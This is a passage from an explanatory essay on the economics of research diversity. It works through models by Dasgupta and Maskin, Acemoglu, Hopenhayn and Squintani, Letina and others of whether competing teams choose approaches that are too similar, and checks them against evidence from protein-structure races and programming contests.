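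The example from the end of the last section, in which an approach at distance d from the middle succeeded with probability 0.3 − 0.8d², fits this model. The table shows which approaches two competing teams would end up choosing.

| Reward for succeeding alone, as a multiple of the reward when both succeed | Distance between the teams | Correlation coefficient | Chance that at least one succeeds |
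|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 34.2% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 34.6% |
| Efficient portfolio | 0.41 | 0.59 | 34.7% |

A multiple of 2 means that two successful teams split the prize. The teams then choose approaches less than half as far apart as they should be, but society's chance of a solution is less than two percentage points below the best possible. The loss is small because the best pair of approaches is only slightly better than similar pairs. In the example of A and B, the loss was 12 points because there was no approach between the two for a team to choose.

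The bias also shrinks as shared success becomes less valuable to the teams. For example, two firms that develop equivalent drugs may compete so hard on price that neither earns much. In the extreme case, a team earns something only if it succeeds and its rival fails, which is also the only case in which it adds to what society would have had anyway. Its expected reward is then proportional to its marginal value, so it chooses the approach that society would want. In this version of the model, crowding therefore results from what a team still earns when its rival also succeeds, whereas Dasgupta and Maskin attribute it to winner-takes-all rewards.

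### Spending too much and taking too much risk

The same externality can have the opposite effect. In Proposition 4, Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the two teams' results are independent and that a team can improve its prospects by spending more. Competing teams then spend too much. Suppose a rival is sure to produce a result worth 9. A team can produce one worth 8, or spend another 5 and produce one worth 10. It spends the extra 5 to win a prize of 10, although society gains only 1 over the rival's result.

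In Proposition 5, the teams' results are again independent, but a team now chooses how risky its approach is, meaning how widely its result may vary around a fixed average. In Dasgupta and Maskin's illustration, the rival's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and the team can choose the same range or a range from 3 to 6. Choosing the wider range raises the team's expected prize by 0.28, from 2.33 to 2.61, and lowers the rival's by 0.06, so society gains 0.22. If the riskier approach cost an extra 0.25, the team would still choose it, even though society would be slightly worse off. Choi and Gerlach (2011) explain in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects* that a team has little reason to avoid very bad results because it gets nothing whenever it loses, however bad its result is. They also cite a 1994 model by Cabral that allows more than one winner and can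 produce too little risk-taking.

Dasgupta and Maskin prove Proposition 5 only for distributions in which very good results are not too rare. The precise condition is that quality multiplied by its probability density rises with quality. The uniform ranges in their illustration meet this condition, but the lognormal payoffs in Scherer's dartboard experiment violate it for every result above the median. If research payoffs are that uneven, the proposition can't be used to tell whether competing teams take too much risk or too little.

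### What the result depends on

The teams crowd together in Dasgupta and Maskin's model only if variety is costly. Suppose the cost in the worked example were 10d² instead of 30d². Even half the benefit of moving outward would then cover a team's costs all the way to the end of the line, so the two teams would go to opposite ends, which is also best for society. Dasgupta and Maskin say of their general model, too, that if moving apart only lowers the correlation, competing teams choose the greatest possible variety, and this is best for society. Someone who suspects crowding in a real field should therefore find out how much more an unusual approach costs a team, or how much it lowers the team's chance of success.

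On this point Dasgupta and Maskin cite an earlier model, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee's *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), in which competing firms choose how risky their research is or how closely it is correlated with their rivals' research. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither society nor the firms have "any preference for correlation per se". Firms and society therefore don't disagree about correlation itself, just as they wouldn't if both preferred the greatest variety. They can still disagree about risk, and in the model how much they disagree depends on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how much the parties dislike risk.

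Firms can also find it hard to choose correlation and risk separately. In a 1984 working paper of the same title, firms choose how much weight to put on alternative "knowledge bases", and the weights affect both. Suppose two laboratories can each draw on chemistry, genetics or an equal mixture, and that the two fields succeed independently and are equally uncertain. If both laboratories choose the mixture, they are running the same project. If one specialises in chemistry and the other in genetics, their projects are independent, but each has twice the variance of the mixture. A laboratory's taste for risk would then affect how varied the projects are, even if it ignored its rival.

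Proposition 2 applies less widely than its conclusion suggests, because it requires good and bad results to be equally likely. This excludes research with many failures and a few enormous successes. Proposition 3 allows success to be unlikely but treats every success as equally valuable. Neither proof covers the case in which a few successes are worth far more than the rest. Even in that case, a team that chose an approach less like its rival's could still create benefits that it did not capture.

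Dasgupta and Maskin also chose their cost functions so that each team's problem, and society's, has a single best answer that can be reached by small improvements. They acknowledge that without this assumption their results are only local. Society would still gain if the teams moved slightly further apart than they are in equilibrium, but the best portfolio might be quite different. For example, it might keep one team on the conventional approach and send the other to the far end of the line. A funder could use a local result to decide whether to move the teams closer together or further apart, but not how far to move them.

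The number of teams is fixed at two. In the example of A and B, a third team would expect 13.3 if it joined the others on A and 14.7 if it chose B, assuming successful teams share the prize equally. It would therefore choose B, and society would get its 52 percent chance after all, at the cost of another team. Dasgupta and Maskin note that free entry can attract the wrong number of teams, but they set this problem aside, along with differences in ability, effort that a funder cannot observe, and winners rarely capturing the full value of what they discover.

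The model also assumes that teams don't learn as they work. Suppose both teams start on A, discover after a year whether it works, and turn to B if it does not. Society's chance of a solution is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52 percent, the same as if the teams had split up at the start. In the 12 percent of cases where only B works, crowding delays the solution by a year rather than preventing it. The harm from crowding therefore depends on how quickly teams recognise failure and how easily they can switch.

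Some later models reach different conclusions. Choi and Gerlach find that when a product needs two components, firms crowd onto the easier one. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) shows that firms can spread out too much if each can shut rivals out of an approach by getting to it first.

### Multiple discoveries

Dasgupta and Maskin began with an observation from the sociology of science, that researchers working independently often make the same discovery. Merton called these discoveries "multiples". William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. In 1961 Merton suggested that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

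Merton did not think multiples proved that researchers duplicate one another's work too much. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so he argued that a funder who cut the number of grants to avoid duplication might end up with no discovery at all. A published discovery can also go unnoticed, and a second discoverer makes it more likely that the field will take it up. Merton wanted to know how much redundancy would make a solution likely without wasting effort, but admitted that he had barely formulated the problem. Nelson had worked out a version of it for aircraft prototypes two years earlier.

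The worked example with the table supports Merton's caution. When two competing teams split the prize, both succeed in 79 percent of the cases where either does. In the efficient portfolio, the figure is 54 percent. So if both teams solved more than half of all the problems that were solved, that alone would not show that the teams were too close together. As Dasgupta and Maskin say, the question is whether there are too many multiples on average, and answering it requires an estimate of how many an efficient portfolio would produce.

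Multiples are also less common than the famous cases suggest. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists such as Ogburn and Thomas's show that multiples happen but not how often, because they were not drawn from a complete record of discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but Clancy estimates from the answers that the risk for any one project was only about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where a shared database records nearly all completed work, the figure was 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Among US patents it was about 0.02 percent. Clancy adds that independent discovery seems more common for ideas that people already know will be important.

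These low rates don't show that researchers spread out enough, either, because two teams that take the same approach and both fail produce no multiple. In the worked example, that is by far the most common outcome.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples in a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely displaced an earlier paper as the work that later researchers cite, and treated those that displaced the same paper as multiples. If discoveries were rare, independent events, the number of discoverers per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are extremely rare. Li and colleagues found many more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce, and Merton's 264 cases show the same pattern.

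Researchers therefore seem to gather around certain problems, but they can still approach the same problem differently. One pair that Li and colleagues discuss, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s, Church using a formal calculus of functions and Turing an imaginary machine. A funder with money for two approaches might well have chosen both.

Dasgupta and Maskin call it a "tentative conclusion" that there are too many multiples, but they end the paper one paragraph later by saying that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" Their propositions give conditions under which competing teams choose approaches that are too similar, but the paper has no data on academics and doesn't estimate the size of the bias. In the examples here, society's loss from crowding ranges from less than 2 percentage points to about 17, depending on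 which approaches are available and how good they are.

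## Finding which approaches competition neglects, and when it spreads effort enough

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams choose similar approaches because a team that tries something unusual bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rival. The model has only one problem and rewards success immediately, so it doesn't cover two other ways researchers may neglect useful work. They may avoid work that will be useful only later, or ignore a modest problem because everyone is working on a more valuable one. In some other models, competition produces enough variety or even too much.

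### Technologies that matter later

Until the 2000s, almost all vehicle research went into improving petrol vehicles, although many people expected a large market for alternatives. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) suggests an explanation. A firm can sell an improved petrol car immediately, but it has to wait for a market to sell an improved electric car, and by then somebody else will probably have made a better one. Society still gains from the early work because later inventors build on it, but they don't pay the firm that did it.

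His simplest example has two periods. One technology is in use now, and with probability p a second technology replaces it in the next period. (Here p is the chance of a switch, not of success.) Both technologies have a quality of 1, and an improvement raises that to 1 + λ. A scientist has one unit of time to divide between them. Spending x of it on a technology improves it with probability h(x), and each additional bit of time helps less than the one before. With probability v, other scientists improve on the result before the second period, and the original scientist then earns nothing more.

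An improvement to the current technology pays once in the first period, and again in the second if there is no switch and nobody has overtaken it. An improvement to the later technology pays only if the switch happens and nobody has overtaken it. Leaving out the factor 1 + λ, which multiplies both, the two successes are worth

1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) and p(1 − v)

to the scientist. Suppose that p = 0.5, v = 0.8 and h(x) = √x. The two values are then 1.1 and 0.1. The scientist does best when the last hour spent on each technology is equally valuable. With a square root, this means dividing the time in proportion to the squares of the two values, so the later technology gets 0.01/(1.21 + 0.01), or about 0.8 percent.

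A planner choosing for society would also count the benefit of somebody else building on the scientist's result. This adds (1 − p)v(1 + λ) to the value of improving the current technology and pv(1 + λ) to the value of improving the later one. If λ = 0.2, both additions are 0.48, so the values become 1.58 and 0.58. The planner would spend about 12 percent of the time on the later technology. The table shows how the two choices depend on the chance of being overtaken.

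| Chance of being overtaken (v) | Scientist's time on the later technology | Planner's time on the later technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 12.3% |

If nobody will overtake the scientist, the scientist and the planner agree. As overtaking becomes more likely, the scientist gives up on the later technology, while the planner favors it slightly more. Neglect of the later technology should therefore be worst in fast-moving fields.

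The loss in this example is modest, because the planner's division raises total value by only 3.5 percent. It raises the chance of improving the later technology from 9 to 34 percent but lowers the chance for the current one from almost 100 to 94 percent. However, Acemoglu counts a technology's whole quality as the value of improving it, including the quality it already had. If the planner counted only the increase in quality, the best share for the later technology would be about 20 percent, and the scientist's choice would lose about 7 percent of the possible gain.

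Acemoglu's full model has an endless series of technologies that researchers improve until others replace them. Scientists may all work on technologies already in use and neglect their successors. Moving a few scientists to the successors raises long-run growth only if technologies are replaced more often than they are improved. That condition is hard to meet. Petrol cars, for example, went through many improvements before electric cars began to displace them. The condition is this strict because a successor in the model can fall only a fixed distance behind the current technology. After that, it improves whenever the current technology does, even if nobody works on it, which soon makes up for the neglect.

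Acemoglu also cautions that even if more research on alternative car technologies would have paid off in hindsight, that would not prove it was the better choice at the time.

A patent system could in principle correct the bias by making every inventor pay all the earlier inventors whose work was useful to them. Acemoglu points out that makers of lasers would then owe royalties to Einstein and Bohr. He puts more hope in differences between researchers. Those who have a talent for the later technology, expect the switch sooner or enjoy the work may choose it even when another technology pays better.

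In the two-period example, optimism alone would shift little research to the later technology. A scientist who thought the switch 90 percent likely would still spend only 3 percent of the time on it, because somebody else would probably overtake the work. To choose the planner's 12 percent, a scientist would have to value success there at about four times what it pays. Acemoglu proves that a wider range of abilities can raise growth, but only when it moves a small number of scientists. An extreme range could send almost half of all scientists to technologies not yet in use, which may be too many.

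### Whether a crowd repels or attracts

Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, simplifies the model and also finds that competition neglects alternatives, but shows that this neglect can make research more varied. Suppose that an alternative is twice as easy to improve as the current technology and has a 10 percent chance each year of replacing it. If all researchers worked on current technologies, each technology would improve about once every five years. With a discount rate of 5 percent, competition puts 12.5 percent of research into alternatives. The planner would put all of it there, because improvements to the alternative are easier to make and will still be useful after the switch. Competition therefore produces a more varied but worse portfolio than the planner would, and a funder who measured only variety would miss the problem.

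Kortum also doubts these models' explanation of why researchers stay away from a field. In the models, more people working on batteries makes each new battery obsolete sooner, which discourages others from joining. Kortum conjectures that a growing group more often attracts newcomers, at least up to a point, because battery researchers learn from one another and invent things that work together. On this view, electric cars were slow to arrive because the field lacked "a critical mass". He calls this speculative and has no formal model of it.

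The two explanations call for different grants. If researchers stay away because they expect others to overtake them, a funder can pay a few people to work on the alternative and expect some benefit from each. If the field lacks a critical mass, a few isolated grants may achieve almost nothing, and the funder should pay for a large group or leave the approach alone. A funder could check whether existing teams made faster progress after newcomers arrived the last time the field grew. If they did, Kortum's explanation is more likely.

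### Rushing to the most valuable problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition sends too many researchers to "hot" problems, the ones with the highest expected returns. A problem can be hot because its solution is valuable or because it is easy to solve. In their model, researchers choose among different problems rather than among approaches to one problem, so solving one problem leaves the others just as valuable.

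Crowding can eliminate the entire gain from having a valuable problem to work on. Suppose that 70 researchers can each work either on a problem worth 300 or on one of many lesser problems, where each researcher expects to produce 1. On the valuable problem, each of the first 20 researchers adds one percentage point to the chance of a solution, and any others add nothing. Once 20 researchers are working on it, the expected reward is 60, and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. Researchers keep joining until there are 60 of them and the expected reward per person has fallen to 1. Together with the ten who work on lesser problems, they produce 70 in total, the same as if the valuable problem did not exist. Sending 20 researchers to it and 50 to the lesser problems would have produced 110.

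In standard models of patent races, the value of an extra researcher falls gradually as more researchers join a problem. Suppose two problems are worth 4 and 16 times as much as the least valuable problem that anyone works on. The efficient allocation puts three times as many researchers on the more valuable problem as on the other, while competition puts five times as many. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that correcting this misallocation would raise the total value of research by at most about 20 percent if the values of problems follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are worth far more than the rest.

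Researchers also solve valuable problems too soon. In another example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher working on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two have a 1/2 chance. With only one period, the expected value to society would be 1.5 whether both worked on the better problem or they split up. Over two periods, splitting up is slightly better, with an expected total of 2.55 against 2.5, because it is more likely to leave the better problem unsolved after the first period, and both researchers can then work on it in the second. But if one researcher starts on the better problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both start with the better problem.

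Their largest estimates of waste come from the cost of moving researchers between problems. When somebody solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to start again on another. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that researchers keep joining a valuable problem until the total cost of moving them afterwards equals its extra value over the least valuable problem anyone works on. Suppose that least valuable problem is worth 5 and each move costs 1. A problem worth 20 then attracts 15 researchers, whose moves cost 15, so society gains only 5 from solving it. Lowering the cost of each move does not help, because more researchers join. If a move cost 0.1, the same problem would attract 150 researchers and their moves would still cost 15.

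Hopenhayn and Squintani use estimates of patent values to calculate that competition would produce about 28 percent of the best possible value if each move between problems cost 1 million, falling to about 17 percent as that cost approaches zero. The calculation, which they describe as back-of-the-envelope, depends heavily on the role of moving costs. In this version of the model, new problems arrive at a fixed rate and researchers eventually solve the same ones however they divide themselves up, so the entire loss consists of moving costs.

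The result also changes abruptly if moving between problems is completely free. If the stock of problems is fixed and every extra researcher helps as much as the first, everyone should then work on the most valuable problem until somebody solves it and go on to the next, which is exactly what competition produces. The loss grows as moves get cheaper but disappears when they are free, so the estimates are hard to apply to a field where moving is nearly free. They are more relevant where people retrain or rebuild equipment every time a rival beats them.

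Patents do not prevent this crowding, even if they reward every solution with its full value to society. Researchers crowd onto a problem because nobody owns it, and patents give rights only over solutions.

### Stronger competition can widen variety

In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which would have left the military with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. The military already paid for most of the research. According to *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), officials worried mainly that the merger would reduce the variety of approaches.

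In Letina's model, each firm can pursue as many approaches as it likes. Exactly one approach will work, and each is equally likely to be it, but some cost more than others. A firm will pay more for an approach its rival ignores, because success there would leave it without competition. In the two-firm version in *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024), both firms pursue the cheapest approaches, neither pursues the most expensive, and only one pursues those in between.

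Suppose two firms can each pursue any of 100 approaches, and approach k costs 0.02k. If only one firm finds the solution, it earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. If both or neither find it, competition lowers what each can earn. When competition is weak, let each firm earn 40 if both succeed and 30 if neither does. A firm alone on an approach has a 1 percent chance of raising its earnings from 30 to 100, which is worth 0.70, so at least one firm pursues each of the first 35 approaches. Joining a rival on an approach brings a 1 percent chance of earning 40 instead of nothing, which is worth 0.40, so both firms pursue the first 20.

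| | Each firm's earnings if both succeed | Each firm's earnings if neither succeeds | Approaches pursued | Approaches pursued by both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | 40 | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| Strong competition | 20 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| Merged firm | n/a | 60 | 20 | 0 |

Stronger competition makes the old product less profitable, so a firm gains more from being the only one with a new product. It also makes a shared success less valuable. Firms therefore try a wider variety of approaches and duplicate each other's work less. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model of success and failure, teams likewise crowd into the same approaches less when shared success earns them less.

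The merged firm has no reason to pursue an approach twice. But even without the innovation, it earns at least the 60 that the two firms earned together, so success would raise its earnings by no more than 40. It therefore pursues at most 20 approaches, and the chance of a solution falls from 35 percent to 20 percent or less. Letina proves that mergers reduce both variety and duplication, or leave them unchanged, unless the merged firm becomes more efficient.

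Strong competition can still produce too little variety. Letina finds that in a large class of models where firms sell identical products, they always pursue too few approaches to cutting production costs. Duplication also has some value in the model, because if two firms have the innovation, they compete and customers pay less. A funder who counts only whether anybody solved the problem will miss this benefit.

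The effect of mergers is less clear in other models. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019), in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, study firms that divide their effort between two projects. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani's summary, firms put too much into the more profitable project and too little into the one society needs more, and a merger reduces only the first distortion. Brunner and colleagues find that a joint venture can increase the variety of approaches when borrowing is expensive, because the partners no longer pay twice for the same approach and can spend the savings on others. Unlike merged firms, the partners still compete to sell the product.

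### When the number of firms makes no difference

Farrell and colleagues describe a case, first analysed by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in 1987, in which the number of firms has no effect on variety. Firms sell identical products and compete so hard on price that a successful project earns money only if every other project fails. Suppose each project costs c and has an independent chance p of success, and a sole success earns π. Firms keep adding projects as long as

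π p(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹ ≥ c,

where K is the total number of projects in the industry. It makes no difference who owns the other projects, because any success among them would wipe out the new project's profit.

This is the marginal rule for a single funder, with the profit π in place of V, the value of a solution to society, so competition would produce the efficient number of projects if a sole winner earned the full value. With a value of 100, and a cost of 2 and a success probability of 0.1 per project, that number is 16, whether one firm runs them all or 16 firms run one each. If the winner could capture only half the value, the industry would run nine projects. If the winner could earn more than its solution was worth to society, for example by taking customers from existing products, the industry would run too many.

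The number of firms matters again when competition is less intense. Farrell and colleagues model an industry in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce, so a firm can profit even if a rival also succeeds. More firms means more chances to profit from research, but each firm has smaller sales over which to spread the cost of that research. In their example, the total number of projects is highest with four firms, while the benefit to society is highest with six, because additional firms also keep prices down.

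Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, find another case in which rivalry does not harm the firms. Two firms race for a patent and can use a traditional method or an unproven new one. The firms behave as a cartel would if and only if they are equally able to exploit the new method. A cartel's choices maximise the firms' combined profits but may not be best for society.

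### Blocking a rival

Pre-emption means taking an opportunity so that a rival can't. Farrell and colleagues show how it can produce too much variety, using an example in which firms can separately patent two approaches to the same problem. Suppose a firm is certain to succeed with the first approach. It earns 100 if it is the only firm with a solution, but if a rival patents the second approach, each earns 30. The rival has an even chance of doing so. Patenting the second approach before the rival does would be worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 35 to the firm, so it would spend up to 35 on an approach that society doesn't need. Customers would also lose the benefit of competition.

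A firm may do this even when concentrating on one approach would be more productive. It can get a similar advantage by hiring scarce specialists for an approach mainly to make them more expensive for its rivals.

Pre-emption spreads firms out when their results would replace one another, but it draws them together when a product needs several parts. Choi and Gerlach explain that a firm with a patent on one component can demand payment from whoever develops the others, so firms rush to claim the easier component and too few work on the harder one.

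Cardon and Sasaki (1998) show in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering* that firms may also choose the same technology when another is equally promising and costs no more. In Dasgupta and Maskin's main model, by contrast, teams crowd together only if variety is costly. Van Cayseele (2001), in *Preemptive Search and R&D Clustering Revisited*, explains the reasoning with two firms and two technologies that lead to competing products. If the firms choose different technologies, they compete in the market from the start. If they choose the same one, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. The winner has a monopoly for one period while the loser develops the other technology.

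Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a period, two competing firms earn 35 each, and developing a technology costs 20. Over two periods, a firm that separates from its rival earns 70 − 20 = 50. If both choose the same technology, each has an even chance of winning 100 + 35 or of earning only 35 after paying for a second project. The expected total is

−20 + 0.5 × 135 + 0.5 × (35 − 20) = 55.

The firms therefore choose the same technology, and customers wait an extra period for the second product. A higher project cost makes choosing the same technology less attractive, because the loser pays for two projects. If each project cost 32, a firm would expect 37 from choosing the same technology and 38 from choosing different ones, so the firms would choose different ones.

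Van Cayseele objects that nothing stops the winner from pursuing the second patent too. In the example, the loser would then have only an even chance of earning 35, worth 17.5 on average, which is less than the cost of 20. It would give up, and the winner would keep its monopoly. The firms would now expect 80 from choosing the same technology, and the second product would never appear. With other costs, allowing a firm to hold both patents can make firms more likely to choose different technologies, because if they chose the same one, both would have to pay for two races.

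### Diagnosing a field

The table sorts these results by features of a field that a funder can investigate. "Enough" means that competition produces about as much variety as society would want, which may be very little.

| Feature | Condition in the field | Variety under competition | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Teams that succeed together still earn something, and variety is costly | Too little | Dasgupta and Maskin |
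| Reward | Only a sole success pays, and it pays its full value to society | Enough | Farrell and colleagues |
| Reward | Only a sole success pays, and it pays more than its value to society | Too much | Farrell and colleagues |
| Cost | Unusual approaches cost no more and are just as likely to work | Enough | Dasgupta and Maskin |
| Timing | Work will pay only later, and others will probably overtake it | Too little | Acemoglu |
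| Timing | Work will pay only later, but nobody will overtake it | Enough | Acemoglu |
| Timing | A temporary monopoly pays well, and the loser can try the other technology next | Too little | Cardon and Sasaki |
| Choice of problem | Researchers crowd each other on valuable problems, or pay to move afterwards | Too little | Hopenhayn and Squintani |
| Number of teams | Firms merge without becoming more efficient | The same or less than before | Letina |
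| Number of teams | Only a sole success pays | Unaffected by the number of firms | Farrell and colleagues |
| Pre-emption | Firms can block rivals from alternative solutions | Possibly too much | Farrell and colleagues |
| Pre-emption | Firms can block rivals from parts that everyone needs | Too little | Choi and Gerlach |

A real field may meet several of these conditions at once. For example, battery firms may avoid unusual chemistries because they are expensive, while patenting familiar alternatives to keep rivals out. The models do not show which effect would be larger. The funder could check whether firms are developing the alternatives they have patented. If most of those patents are unused, the firms may be trying far fewer approaches than their patents suggest.

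## Checking the models against evidence on how researchers choose

The models in the last two sections predict researchers' choices from what they expect to earn. They are hard to test in most fields because journals record successes but seldom who else was working on the same problem. The best evidence comes from a few unusual settings, mainly an archive of protein structures and a series of online programming contests.

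### What the second team gets

Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the first or best team takes all or almost all of the reward. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what the second team loses in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, at about the time they submit their paper, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. If a second team deposits the same structure during that time, it must have finished without seeing the first team's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

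| Outcome | First team | Effect of coming second |
|---|---|---|
| Paper published | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Paper in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6.2 percentage points lower |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 21% fewer |
| Paper among the most-cited tenth of its year | 14.9% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

The second team therefore collects about 44 percent of the pair's citations, which contradicts a strict winner-takes-all assumption. Winners came slightly more often from leading universities, but adjusting for such differences between teams barely changed the estimates. Timing mattered more. Teams that published within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, while a team that published eight months later received about half as many as the winner.

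These figures cover teams that had already finished. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but were still working when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit a structure than teams that lost the race after depositing, and they tended to use the time to add further structures or study what the protein does. A losing team can turn a duplicate into a different project, which the models do not allow for. Teams that gave up before depositing anything left no record, so the worst losses may be missing from the data.

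Losing also affects later work. Papers that researchers on the losing team published over the next five years received 20 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers. For early-career researchers, the gap was 34 percent.

Researchers choose projects based on their expectations, so their beliefs about these penalties matter more for the models than the penalties themselves. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents expected the second team to receive 59 percent fewer citations, almost three times the true penalty. They estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, but the actual chance was about 3 percent.

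Giving the second team to finish a good share of the credit need not reduce crowding, since teams have more reason to join a rival's approach when finishing second still earns credit. Suppose approach A has a 40 percent chance of success, two teams working on it are equally likely to finish first, and the first to finish gets the same credit whether or not the other finishes later. The table shows how likely approach B must be to succeed before a team would leave A for it.

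| Second team's reward, as a share of the first team's | Chance of success that B needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| 41%, as structural biologists expect | 32% |
| 79%, as in the citation data | 37% |

If the second team's citations instead come at the expense of the first team's, so that the total is fixed, B needs a 25 percent chance however the teams divide the credit. Hill and Stein's estimates of how two teams share citations refute the assumption about rewards. They don't test the prediction of crowding, because that would also require knowing how many citations the first team would have received without a rival.

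### What racing does to the work

Hopenhayn and Squintani predict that researchers rush to the most valuable problems. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether this happens in research on protein structures and how it affects the results. They used facts that researchers knew before they started, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th.

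The more promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be in a race. Researchers finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Quality here means technical accuracy, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect, not the importance of the protein.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics researchers as a comparison group. The US government pays these researchers to cover a wide variety of proteins, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others, while researchers outside this group spent less time on promising ones. By this comparison, competition shortened work on the most promising proteins by over four months, or about a fifth, and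 lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

The comparison is valid only if the added difficulty of promising proteins is the same for both groups. Quality also fell with potential among the structural-genomics researchers, though less steeply. If that was because they felt some competition too, the true effect is larger than 0.4. Hill and Stein also supported the result with a survey experiment across several fields that randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

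Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment to do it. Each experiment costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures.

The study supports the prediction that more valuable problems attract more competition. It does not show how many teams should have worked on each protein, so it can't confirm Hopenhayn and Squintani's claim that too many do. It also reveals a harm that Dasgupta and Maskin's model leaves out. Structural biologists in a race seem to spend too little time improving their results because the earlier result wins, whereas in the model's Proposition 4, competing teams spend too much on improvement because the better result wins.

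### Whether more attempts raise the best result

Adding a competitor to a contest brings another attempt at the problem, but it also makes everyone else less likely to win and may discourage them. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured both effects in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from TopCoder, which runs programming contests.

TopCoder assigns entrants to virtual rooms. People in different rooms work on the same problem but compete directly only within their own room. Almost all rooms had 15 to 20 entrants, and the number varied partly because some people signed up but did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each room as a separate contest, and they adjusted for the skill of each room's entrants.

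Each extra entrant lowered the average score by 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score in the room fell by 0.9 points, which was too small a change to distinguish from zero. For the best score, the extra attempt roughly made up for everyone else's loss of effort.

The balance depended on the problem. Some problems belonged to a single field and had a standard method of solution. One was to work out how many playing cards a person could stack to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several fields. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened a problem about basketball strategy, which needed geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, produced a working solution.

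| Type of problem | Effect of one more entrant on the average score | Effect on the best score |
|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 to 20 entrants would therefore lower the best score by about 27 points on a single-field problem and raise it by about 11 on a problem that combines fields. This supports the advice of Nelson and others to run more attempts when the best approach is unclear. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically clear, but judging by the standard errors, chance alone could explain a rise as small as 2.2 points per added entrant. Boudreau and colleagues also inferred effort from scores instead of observing it.

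The contests are a weaker test of whether to fund a second or third approach. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than a single attempt, but the best of 20 is only 0.13 better than the best of 15. TopCoder's rooms already had enough programmers to get most of the gain from extra attempts. Several programmers may also choose the same method, so a room of 20 may try fewer than 20 approaches.

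Discouragement, like a shortage of specialists, can make the marginal rule overstate the value of a new team competing for a single prize. Teams with secure grants have less reason to reduce their effort when another joins.

### What happens when rivals see unfinished work

Competing teams usually hide their work until it is finished. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when others can see it sooner. They gave 733 people two weeks to write a program for a problem in computational biology, and randomly divided them into three groups. In the first, nobody saw anyone else's solution until the end. In the second, everyone in the group could immediately see and copy from every solution. The third worked under a mixture of the two rules. Experts then classified each solution by which of ten techniques it used, and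 counted each combination as a separate approach.

| | Shared at the end | Mixture | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

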